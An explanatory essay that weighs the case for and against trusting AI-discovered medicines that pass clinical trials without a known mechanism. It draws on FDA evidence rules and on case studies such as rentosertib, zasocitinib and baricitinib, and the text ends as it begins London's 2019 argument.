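# AI discoveries that work but are not understood: the case for trusting them and the case against

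## What the argument says and the terms it depends on

Researchers now use artificial intelligence to choose which molecules to test as medicines, and doctors use it to read scans and suggest treatments. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people can test their outputs but nobody can follow what goes on inside. Doctors, regulators, statisticians and philosophers disagree about how far medicine and science should rely on these systems' results when the results work in tests but have no explanation.

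Suppose an AI model, trained on records of how millions of molecules behave in cells, proposes a pill for chronic migraine. The chemists who make the molecule can't see why it should help, but the company tests it anyway. In a trial of 2,000 patients, those on the pill have half as many days of migraine as those on a placebo, and the doctors running the trial find no serious side effects. Laboratories then spend two years looking for an explanation and find none. The two sides disagree about whether a doctor should prescribe the pill.

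Optimists about AI in medicine say yes, and their argument has four steps:

1. Clinical trials show whether a treatment helps patients, however it works and whoever or whatever proposed it.
2. Medicine already accepts treatments on that basis, including some that nobody can explain.
3. AI will supply many more treatments, and some of them will come without an explanation.
4. So the lack of a known mechanism is no reason to hold back a treatment that has passed its trials.

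The argument depends mostly on step 1, and in particular on the word "helps", which must cover safety as well as benefit for the conclusion to follow. Step 2 appeals to precedent, but an established practice can be a bad one. Step 3 makes the question more important without strengthening the case for any single pill. The conclusion concerns only prescribing, so an optimist can accept all four steps and still want laboratories to keep looking for an explanation.

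### Three different black boxes

People on both sides use "black box" for three different things, and the argument is much stronger for some of them than for others.

One thing that may not be understood is the AI that finds the treatment. In the migraine case, nobody can say why the model picked that molecule out of millions. This hardly matters to the patient, because the model plays no part in the trial. The trial tests a molecule with a known structure, which chemists can make, weigh and check for purity, and it would be worth just as much if the idea had come from a dream or a clerical error. Biologists may also work out quite easily what the molecule does in the body, even if nobody can reconstruct why the model chose it.

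The treatment itself can also be a black box, and the four steps fit this case best. Suppose a pill stops migraines, but how it does so is unknown. Every tablet contains the same substance, so evidence from the tablets in the trial applies to the tablets in the pharmacy. But patients vary, and without a known mechanism, doctors have less to go on when treating someone unlike the people in the trial, such as a pregnant woman or a man taking four other drugs.

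The four steps need rewriting for AI programs used in care, such as one that reads a scan and reports a likely tumour, because a program gives a new output for every patient and its accuracy can drop when the scans come from a different hospital or machine. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out the two main views on when a doctor may use the output of an opaque program. On what Holm calls the Validation View, the program must have met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have an explanation of why the program gave that output. Supporters of the Validation View argue that doctors already prescribe medicines whose workings remain unclear after decades of research, because randomised trials support them, and that software should not have to meet a higher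 standard. Holm sides with the Explanation View, at least where doctor and patient decide together, because the doctor needs reasons to offer the patient when they discuss the choice. That reply doesn't apply to the migraine pill, so a person can consistently accept the pill and reject the program.

### Mechanism, target and trial

A treatment's mechanism of action is the chain of biological causes by which it produces its effect. Its target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug is meant to act on. For example, the cancer drug imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, in which two genes fuse and produce an abnormal enzyme that makes white blood cells multiply. That enzyme is the drug's target. The mechanism is the whole chain in which imatinib blocks the enzyme, the cells stop multiplying, the blood returns to normal and the patient lives longer. Researchers can know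 a drug's target and still be wrong about the rest of its mechanism.

A trial can do without all of this because of randomisation. Patients given a new pill may improve, or seem to, for reasons unrelated to the pill. The disease may ease by itself, people may feel better because they expect to, and doctors who hope for a result may see one. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets the comparison, so the two groups differ only by luck in age, severity, genes and everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. If neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what, their hopes affect both groups alike. A gap in outcomes too large to put down to luck must then come from the pill. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require a theory of migraine, which is the best argument for step 1 and the reason it is more than a rule of thumb.

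Drugs normally go through three phases of such testing in people, which the US Code of Federal Regulations describes in *Phases of an investigation*. Phase 1 is the first use of the drug in humans. Researchers raise the dose, watch for side effects and study how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 looks for early evidence of benefit, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand patients and is meant to provide the evidence regulators need to weigh benefit against risk and the information doctors need on the label. A trial large enough to show a common benefit can still be too small to reveal a rare harm.

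Trials also differ in what they measure. Some measure what patients care about, such as survival or days of pain, while others use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood value that stands in for the real outcome. The US approved imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts. Using a surrogate means relying on biology again, because someone has to justify the belief that a better blood count means a longer life.

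### What US law asks for

On its face, American law would let the migraine pill onto the market. Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* gives seven grounds on which the government must refuse a new drug. Four concern safety and manufacture: inadequate safety tests, results that fail to show the drug is safe, too little information to judge its safety, and poor production methods. The other three are missing patent information, a misleading label, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its maker says it does. The law defines that evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. An unknown mechanism is not among the seven grounds. The applicant also doesn't have to explain how it found the drug, so the use of an opaque AI to find it is no obstacle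 either.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a prescription drug's label must also have a subsection headed "Mechanism of action", which summarises what researchers have established at each level from the receptor up to the whole body. If nobody knows the mechanism, the maker has to say so there. The heading is still part of the standard label format in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. So step 2 is right that an effective drug can be legal even if its mechanism is unknown.

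A drug's mechanism still matters, however, because it affects how much evidence the regulator asks for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, long expected two good trials by default. In practice, the most common number of studies behind a new approval fell to one in 2017, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026). In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the norm. But they kept an exception that lets the FDA ask for further trials if a drug's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific". Makary led the agency at the time and Prasad led its centre for biological products; both have since left those posts.

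The agency gave the statistical reason in June 2026, in the draft of the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The usual test allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. What share of the drugs that pass are useless is another matter, and depends on how many of the drugs going in were any good. If *p* is the share of tested drugs that work, and a working drug has a 90% chance of passing, then

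share of passes that are mistakes = 0.025(1 − *p*) / [0.025(1 − *p*) + 0.9*p*]

If 1,000 drugs each go through one trial and half of them work, about 450 good drugs pass along with 12 or 13 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of the passes are mistakes. If only 20 of the 1,000 work, 18 good drugs pass along with about 25 useless ones, so most of the passes are mistakes, even though the trials are just as well run. A second trial of those drugs would leave about 16 good ones and probably no useless ones, which is why the FDA used to ask for two trials.

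These figures are only an illustration, but the FDA applies the same reasoning to mechanisms. The agency notes in the draft that when scientists understand neither the disease nor the drug well, the odds beforehand may be low enough that the usual 2.5% test is too lax for a single trial. The maker of the migraine pill would also have trouble finding confirmatory evidence. It could not provide laboratory evidence of how the drug works, because the mechanism is unknown. For the same reason, it could not show that similar drugs have similar mechanisms, and trials of those drugs count only to the extent that they do. The maker would therefore need a second trial, or a single one with very persuasive results.

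None of this is binding. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the draft leaves the statutory standard unchanged, and the FDA took comments on it until September 22. Still, the draft shows how the agency thinks, and it means that step 3 is about more than scale, because a large number of AI proposals changes *p*. A passed trial will be stronger evidence than it is today if the models choose well, and weaker if most of their proposals are unlikely to work.

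For some very rare diseases, however, the FDA accepts a known mechanism in place of some of the evidence a trial would provide. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), also a draft, covers therapies made for a handful of patients, too few for a randomised trial. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), the developer must identify the specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault behind the disease and aim the therapy directly at it. Regulators therefore treat mechanism as a kind of evidence that they can do without when the trials are strong but rely on heavily when trials are impossible.

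### Prediction and explanation

The dispute is older than AI drug discovery. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman divided his profession into two cultures. One tries to describe the process in nature that generated the data. The other, Breiman's own, starts from the view that "nature produces data in a black box" and looks for any algorithm that predicts well on new cases. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who quotes this passage in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), notes that people sometimes describe the split as a difference of aims, between accurate prediction and knowledge of mechanisms. By Breiman's account, the algorithmic culture makes one assumption, that all the data come independently from the same source. This fails when a hospital uses a program on a new kind of patient. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, went much further in "The End of Theory"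 (2008), arguing that with enough data, correlation is sufficient and scientists can stop building models of causes. Optimists about AI medicines don't need so strong a claim. A randomised trial is an experiment, so unlike correlations alone, it establishes that the pill causes the improvement, though it leaves open how.

### Where the positions part

There are three main positions on the argument. Optimists hold that passing a trial is enough, because trials give the best available evidence of whether a treatment helps, and patients' health suffers while they wait for an explanation. Critics concerned with safety reply that trials are too short, too small and too selective to catch every harm, and that doctors who know the mechanism know where to look for the rest. Critics concerned with science would object even if the pill were safe. They distinguish verified findings, which people have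 checked by accepted methods, from understood findings, which people can also explain, defend and contest. They think a science that collects findings that are only verified has given up one of its purposes. These critics can still support prescribing the pill, since they disagree with the optimists more about the purpose of research than about patients.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If drugs with a well-understood mechanism succeed much more often than drugs without one, then not knowing a drug's mechanism is a warning sign even before the trial begins, and the FDA is right to set a higher standard. The Validation View is much stronger if opaque programs behave in hospitals much as opaque drugs behave in bodies. If the programs fail in ways that drugs don't, the precedent in step 2 doesn't support trusting them. And if scientists can usually work out an explanation after a discovery,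 adopting the pill now means losing little understanding in the long run.

AI can propose molecules far faster than anyone can test them in people, and the more it proposes, the more pressure there is to make clinical trials shorter, smaller or fewer. The optimists' case rests entirely on those trials, so step 3 will undermine step 1 unless researchers can speed up trials without weakening the evidence they produce.

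## How far AI has changed drug discovery so far

Step 3 of the optimists' argument, that AI will supply many more treatments, is a forecast. Its best-known version is "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expects AI to compress "the progress that human biologists would have achieved over the next 50-100 years" into five to ten years. He suggests that by then doctors may be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers, and people may live twice as long. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, was about as hopeful on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, saying that an end to disease might be within reach in the next decade or so.

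Amodei reasons that biology owes much of its progress to a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, made by small groups of unusually able researchers. He expects huge numbers of AI systems that can do the same work to make such discoveries far more often, perhaps ten times as often. The five to ten years in his prediction begin only once there is "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He puts its arrival in 2026 at the earliest. The drugs now in late trials came from much older software, so their results can't refute his prediction, but they do show which parts of the work AI has sped up and which it hasn't.

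In November, trade editor Ray Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* reported that Isomorphic had raised $5 billion during the year. Dogum was still "highly doubtful" of the forecast that AI would cure most diseases within ten years.

### Where AI saves time

Before a company can test a drug in people, its chemists must find a compound that acts on the target, then adjust it until it dissolves, isn't broken down too quickly by the liver and doesn't poison animals. AI has made this work much faster. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, reports that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years using older methods, and that its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per project. Other companies report similar gains. Santoro (2026), in an otherwise sceptical essay on the business, cites Absci, which can design a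 working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, whereas the older approach screened millions of compounds.

The companies' figures may exaggerate the gains, but few people dispute that there are some. The disagreement is over how much they matter. Developing a drug takes ten to fifteen years, most of them after the chemists have finished, so saving two years at the start helps but won't compress a century of progress into a decade. So far the industry as a whole isn't getting faster. Roland, a research director at IQVIA, which runs trials and sells data for drug companies, reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that the time from first trial to last grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade.

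### Success rates by phase

AI could also help by choosing better drugs, so that fewer fail. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of how such drugs had done in trials, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* The study came from BCG, a consultancy that advises drug companies, and covered molecules from biotech firms built around AI. Twenty-one of the 24 molecules that had finished Phase 1 succeeded, as did four of the ten that had finished Phase 2. Santoro notes that about half of all drugs normally succeed in Phase 1, and that 40% is ordinary for Phase 2.

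Four successes among ten drugs in Phase 2 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, so the study could have missed a large advantage or a large disadvantage. The Phase 1 result is firmer, since 21 successes out of 24 would be very unlikely if the true rate were a half. But firms chose where to use AI rather than assigning it at random, and a firm that picks a familiar target is less likely to run into an unexpected problem in Phase 1, with or without AI.

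The IQVIA figures address part of that problem because Roland compares small companies' AI projects with other projects from companies of the same kind and size over the latest three years. The AI projects succeeded in Phase 1 75% of the time, well above the others. In Phase 2 the two groups did equally well, and too few drugs had reached Phase 3 to compare. Roland calls the AI group "relatively small" but gives no number. It is small because IQVIA counted only projects where it could verify that AI had played a part. Success rates across the industry did not change. IQVIA and BCG both sell services to the companies they are counting, which gives them some reason to find good news, so IQVIA's finding that AI projects had no advantage in Phase 2 is easier to believe.

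Roland fairly concludes from that flat result that the extra drugs surviving Phase 1 are a real gain. If AI were merely pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them would fail in Phase 2, and they don't. In terms of the earlier calculation, *p*, the share of tested drugs that work, so far seems about the same for AI drugs entering Phase 2 as for any others. A passed Phase 2 trial should therefore be about as strong evidence for an AI drug as for any other.

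However, this gain is in Phase 1, where it helps less than it would in Phase 2. Suppose 100 AI drugs enter Phase 1, 75 pass, and 40% of those pass Phase 2, leaving 30. If every drug passed Phase 1, 40 would get through both phases. If AI instead doubled the Phase 2 success rate, 60 would. Failures also cost more in later phases. Santoro puts the average Phase 1 study at about $4 million, Phase 2 at $13 million, and Phase 3 at $20 million and often far more.

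Santoro attributes the difference between the phases to what each one tests. Phase 1 mostly depends on whether the molecule is stable and the body tolerates it. Chemists know the rules for this and have a lot of data to train models on. Phase 2 depends on whether blocking a particular protein changes the course of a disease, and for most diseases nobody knows enough about the biology to say. On this account, AI does badly where people don't understand the mechanisms, which weakens the hope that it will let medicine do without that understanding.

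### Rentosertib

Rentosertib best supports the optimists' case, because AI had a large part in choosing both its target and its structure. Insilico developed the pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The approved drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the target. The company's software took in molecular measurements of lung tissue from patients, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. Several models then ranked genes by their promise as targets. Scientists had narrowed the search in advance by asking for kinases and receptor kinases, enzymes that switch other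 proteins on or off, and by filtering for new targets that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. The claim in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that the target and the drug were "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence" leaves out those human choices.

The team had tested the method by training models on data from before a certain date and checking whether the models could identify the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This is a sensible test, but it measures how well a model predicts companies' choices, and companies are often wrong about which targets will help patients.

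TNIK wasn't a complete surprise either. According to Ren and colleagues, other researchers had already tied it to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring, including the one that begins with a protein called TGF-β, but nobody had studied it as a target in this disease. A lead investigator on the drug has made the stronger claim that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The AI connected findings already in the literature and put TNIK at the top of a list, and human biologists could see at once why that might be right.

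To design the molecule, the chemists started from published images of TNIK's structure. Kinases use a molecule called ATP, which fits into a pocket in the enzyme, and many existing drugs block this pocket. The team told a second AI system to generate small molecules that would bind to a particular point in TNIK's pocket and reach into a cavity behind it. That cavity varies more between kinases, so reaching into it was meant to keep the drug from affecting other kinases. The first molecules bound tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. The chemists improved them until they had rentosertib. The process took about 18 months, from the search for a target to a candidate drug.

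Rentosertib entered human trials with a proposed mechanism and some evidence for it. In lung cells, the drug suppressed changes that TGF-β triggers and that lead to scarring. Silencing the TNIK gene instead of giving the drug produced many of the same effects, as expected if the drug works through TNIK. The drug also reduced scarring in mice and rats.

But the explanation isn't complete. In a test on a large panel of kinases, rentosertib blocked TNIK most strongly, but at higher doses it also blocked several others, including a receptor for TGF-β itself. Ren and colleagues present this as an advantage, since most of those kinases also play a part in scarring. It also means that a trial alone won't show how much of any benefit came from blocking TNIK. Patients could do just as well even if Insilico was partly wrong about why the drug works.

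After Phase 1 tests in healthy volunteers, including 78 in the main trial, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial at 22 hospitals in China. It randomly assigned 71 patients to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the rates of side effects were similar in all four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rarer ones. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

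The gap of almost 120 millilitres is impressive in a disease where lung capacity normally only goes down, but it is fragile because the trial was small. With about 18 patients in each group, one reading that was off by half a litre would shift a group's average by 28 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years, and lung capacity is a stand-in for what patients want, which is to breathe comfortably and live longer. In Insilico Medicine's announcement, one of the doctors leading the next trial speaks of the drug's potential to "control and even reverse" the disease, a hope that the Phase 3 trial is meant to test.

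Insilico announced the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July 2026, and the first patient took the drug in September. The company plans to enrol about 320 patients in China and compare the drug with placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If the results are good, rentosertib will be the first clear case of an effective drug for which AI both picked a new target and designed the molecule.

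### Zasocitinib and the label "AI-discovered"

The drug most likely to reach patients first is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and the Japanese company Takeda now owns. Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*, describes two Phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, that compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. A separate trial compared zasocitinib with its closest rival, deucravacitinib. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib.

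The FDA is reviewing the drug under its faster Priority Review. Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts it in mid-March. If the FDA approves the drug, many headlines will call it the first AI-discovered drug. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus, which discovered it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, which calculate from known forces how tightly a molecule will bind. But in an interview with the trade publication PharmaVoice, Peter Tummino, the company's head of research, declined to use the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound that dates from 2020.

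Tummino has a point. AI didn't pick the target. Zasocitinib blocks the enzyme TYK2, as does deucravacitinib, which the FDA approved in September 2022, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill*. The mechanism was familiar too. TYK2 passes on signals from IL-23, a protein that drives the inflammation behind psoriasis. Zasocitinib spares the related JAK enzymes, and this selectivity may explain both its strong effect and its good safety record, according to Dermatology Times. Simulations of binding forces are also among the easiest kinds of drug design software to understand.

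Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered therefore depends on how much AI must contribute to a drug's discovery, and there is no agreed threshold. Companies have reason to set it low when they are raising money. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, sets it high, and contrasts rentosertib with "me-better molecules for known targets". Patients have no reason to share his preference for new targets, since zasocitinib is a better molecule for a known target and has the strongest evidence of benefit of any drug that computers have helped to design.

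A third drug, GB-0895, is more like zasocitinib than rentosertib. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise this antibody, which patients with severe asthma would inject every six months. It binds to TSLP, a protein that triggers airway inflammation and that an approved asthma drug already blocks. Two Phase 3 trials, each with a planned 786 patients, should produce results in late 2028 or early 2029.

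### Drugs that failed

Of all these programmes, the company Recursion's lead drug, REC-994, came nearest to the opaque kind of discovery that the optimists' argument is about. Recursion uses machines to photograph huge numbers of cells and software to judge which compounds make diseased cells look healthy again. The method needs no target and no theory of the disease. The company's founders used an early version of it to screen about 2,000 known compounds for cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can cause seizures and strokes. REC-994 was one of the few that worked. Chemists already knew that it removes a harmful form of oxygen, but the hypothesis about why this should repair blood vessels came after the screen.

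In a Phase 2 trial with 62 patients, the drug was safe, and brain scans after a year showed signs that lesions were shrinking in patients on the higher dose. The effect didn't hold up in longer follow-up, which Santoro gives as the reason Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. That history should temper excitement about rentosertib, because the evidence for it is also a promising measurement in a small number of patients over a limited time.

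Verge Genomics used AI to search data from human nervous tissue for a drug target in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The search identified an enzyme called PIKfyve. Before the trials began, Verge's scientists already thought that blocking the enzyme would help nerve cells clear out toxic proteins. The drug, VRG50635, never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 also had a clear rationale, since it blocks receptors that scientists had linked to itching. In a Phase 2a trial in 2023, it relieved neither itching nor inflammation.

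None of these failures is strong evidence against AI, because most drugs fail. Verge and BenevolentAI could each explain how their drug was supposed to work, but their drugs still failed. Before trials, an explanation of how a drug works is a hypothesis, and critics of black boxes need to show that having one makes a drug more likely to succeed.

### Why sceptics call the impact limited

The computational chemist Andreas Bender, working with David Shaywitz, Jack Scannell and others, has made the most thorough case that AI has changed drug discovery less than people think. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, they call the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz explains the reasoning at greater length in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026).

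AI does well when it has enough relevant observations, a goal that people can state precisely, and feedback that is quick, cheap and reliable. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all of these conditions. Biologists had spent decades working out shapes in the laboratory, and proteins fold in much the same way across species, so a model could learn from proteins of every species. DeepMind's AlphaFold did very well at this, but most of the problems that decide whether a drug helps a patient are very different. The final feedback on a drug, for example, comes from a trial that takes years.

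Researchers apply AI to what they can measure, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein. Databases hold more than a million molecules known to be active against some protein, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. A molecule that binds to its target still has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, leave other proteins alone, cause no serious harm and help the patient. AI can therefore become extremely good at producing binders without producing many more drugs. When Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements at different stages of development, better success in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, made the biggest difference, but much of the AI work takes place several years before those trials.

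More data won't automatically fix this. A result from one type of cell at one dose may not hold for another type, let alone a patient, and two laboratories that run what looks like the same experiment can get different answers. If a measurement doesn't predict the outcome in people, collecting more of it can make a model's predictions more precise but not more accurate for patients. Shaywitz reports a similar worry from Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro and thinks the missing ingredient is human biology.

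Sceptics can also point to history. Scannell is known for "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards), the observation that from 1950 onwards, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years. This happened while drug companies were adopting genomics, engineered proteins and machines that test thousands of compounds a day. AI may be different, but people also said that about these technologies. Each was a real advance, yet none visibly improved the industry's overall productivity.

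The paper also bears on whether anyone can understand how a model finds a drug. Its supplement describes a model that separates bitter compounds from non-bitter ones. The features that best distinguished the bitter compounds were pieces of sugar rings. Sugar doesn't make most of those compounds bitter, but many of them came from plants and other natural sources, and natural products often have sugars attached. This mistake is easy to see, but Bender and colleagues warn that similar ones are common in chemical data and usually much harder to spot. Insilico ran a "transparency analysis" that traced TNIK's high score to known features of fibrosis. That is reassuring, but the experiments in which scientists silenced the gene are much better evidence, because they test TNIK itself rather than why the model chose it.

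### The optimists' reply

Optimists mostly accept this record but deny that it predicts much. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports the view of Robert Nelsen, an investor at Arch Venture Partners, that the field needs more data for its models of biology, as well as regulatory reform so that it can move faster. With better data and eventually quantum computers, he says, AI "will fundamentally disrupt the industry". Sceptics also think that the data are the problem, but the two sides disagree about whether better data will come. The article also quotes the chemist and writer Derek Lowe, who isn't sure that anyone can clean up the existing cell data well enough for AI to use.

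A better reply is that clinical trials take so long that the drugs in Phase 3 today reflect what AI could do around 2020. Nimbus identified zasocitinib that year, before ChatGPT was released. These drugs are therefore weak evidence of what AI can do in 2026. The sceptics' own account also leaves room for a sudden change. If AI does well wherever feedback is good, then one reliable laboratory test that predicts how patients will respond would let it do well in a large part of medicine.

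This reply is correct as far as it goes, but if today's results are weak evidence about today's AI, optimists can't cite rentosertib as proof of what is coming either. Nobody will have a good record for current systems until well into the 2030s. In the meantime, better models will make the shortage of trials worse. Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI for biology, expects an abundance of new drug candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problem in the near term. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, agrees, comparing it to seven lanes of traffic feeding into a single toll booth, where a faster car doesn't help.

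### Whether any treatment fits the argument

The argument for adopting treatments that nobody understands requires an AI-discovered treatment that has passed its trials but still has no known mechanism. As of November 2026, the FDA had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This doesn't count new uses for old drugs, where AI has a better record.

In February 2020, Richardson and colleagues at BenevolentAI and Imperial College London used the company's AI-built map of the medical literature to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. They proposed baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. Large randomised trials later confirmed that it saves lives. In the British RECOVERY trial of more than 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those given only the usual care. The FDA approved it for COVID-19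 in 2022. Doctors already knew how the drug calms inflammation, which is its purpose in arthritis. The researchers had also predicted that it would stop the virus from entering cells, but how much that contributes to its benefit remains uncertain.

Merck and Moderna have developed a cancer vaccine that is made separately for each patient. Doctors sequence the patient's tumour, and an algorithm chooses which of its mutations to include in the vaccine. The vaccine is meant to teach the immune system to attack cells with those mutations, and patients take it with the existing drug Keytruda. Primack and Rychlewski call it perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, and the companies have announced that their Phase 3 trial in melanoma met its goals for keeping patients free of recurrence. The general mechanism is known, but because each patient gets a different product, the trial supports the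 whole procedure, including the algorithm, rather than any particular molecule. It's unclear how much of the evidence would still apply if the algorithm changed.

| Treatment | What AI contributed | Mechanism when trials began | Furthest result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | The new use | Known for inflammation, uncertain for the virus | Approved in 2022 |
| Zasocitinib | Part of the molecule's design | Known | Passed Phase 3, under FDA review |
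| Merck and Moderna's cancer vaccine | The choice of mutations for each patient | Known in outline | Passed a Phase 3 trial |
| GB-0895 | Improvements to the antibody | Known | In Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib | The target and the molecule | Proposed, with laboratory support | In Phase 3 |
| REC-994 | The new use | Chemical action known, link to the disease tentative | Dropped after Phase 2 |
| BEN-2293 | The target | Proposed, from known biology | Failed in Phase 2a |
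| VRG50635 | The target | Proposed | Stopped after an early trial |

None of the eight cases matches the migraine pill, so that pill is still hypothetical. Those that have passed Phase 3 all had a mechanism that scientists broadly understood, and the one that began with the least explanation failed. But there are only eight cases, and they were hand-picked, so they can't show that explanation causes success.

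Most AI drug design starts from a target, because the software needs a protein for the molecule to fit and the training data consist largely of molecules paired with proteins. Roland found that the largest share of the AI projects in the IQVIA comparison used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Such a project can rely on a thoroughly opaque model and still produce a drug with a clear rationale.

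That could change if companies rely more on methods like Recursion's, in which researchers look for an effect first and its cause later, or if AI learns to predict directly from patients' records which treatments will help. Even Shaywitz allows that, while understanding a mechanism is a powerful way to predict what a drug will do, a pattern AI finds in the data might also predict it, if the pattern is linked reliably enough to what happens in patients. Until such a drug passes its trials, optimists have to take their precedents from older medicines found without AI.

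## The case for trusting whatever passes trials

Aspirin is one of the most familiar of those older medicines. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for decades before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that cause pain, fever and swelling. His discovery did not change how well the tablets worked. Optimists can point to several other drugs that doctors adopted without knowing how they worked, though researchers now understand some of them much better than others.

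| Drug | In use since | What researchers know of its mechanism today |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 1899 | Well understood: it disables the enzymes that make prostaglandins |
| General anaesthetics | 1846 (ether) | Partly understood: propofol and several others strengthen signals that quieten nerve cells, but how this removes consciousness is unsettled |
| Metformin, for diabetes | 1957 | Partly understood: it makes the liver release less sugar, but researchers dispute how |
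| Paracetamol | 1893 | Disputed: it may act on enzymes in the brain, on nerves through a breakdown product, or both |
| Lithium, for bipolar disorder | 1949 | Unsettled: it blocks at least two enzymes in nerve cells, but nobody has shown which of its effects steadies mood |

Metformin is the best precedent of the five. In a British trial published in 1998, researchers assigned some overweight patients with newly diagnosed diabetes to metformin and others to a treatment based mainly on diet. Over about ten years, the patients on metformin were roughly a third less likely to die. The trial measured survival itself, and its result didn't depend on any theory of how the drug lowers blood sugar.

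Ether and lithium are weaker precedents, because they came into use without modern trials. When a surgeon in Boston operated on a patient under ether in 1846, the effect was plain to everyone in the room. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium had calmed ten patients with mania, and controlled trials came later. Doctors now trust both partly because of decades of experience with many patients, which a new pill lacks when it passes its trials.

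Unexplained drugs are also rarer than these famous cases suggest. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (2012), Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cited estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. They used software to guess the missing targets from each drug's chemical resemblance to other molecules, then searched the literature. Other scientists had already found most of the targets, leaving only 13 FDA-approved drugs without one. A known target isn't a full mechanism, so more than 13 drugs remain unexplained. Still, step 2 of the optimists' argument is true of only a small minority of medicines.

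### London's argument

Precedent alone can't show that prescribing unexplained drugs is wise, but in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London, of Carnegie Mellon University, gave reasons to think it is. London wrote about AI programs that diagnose patients and predict what will happen to them, but most of the argument concerns medicine in general, so it applies at least as well to drugs.

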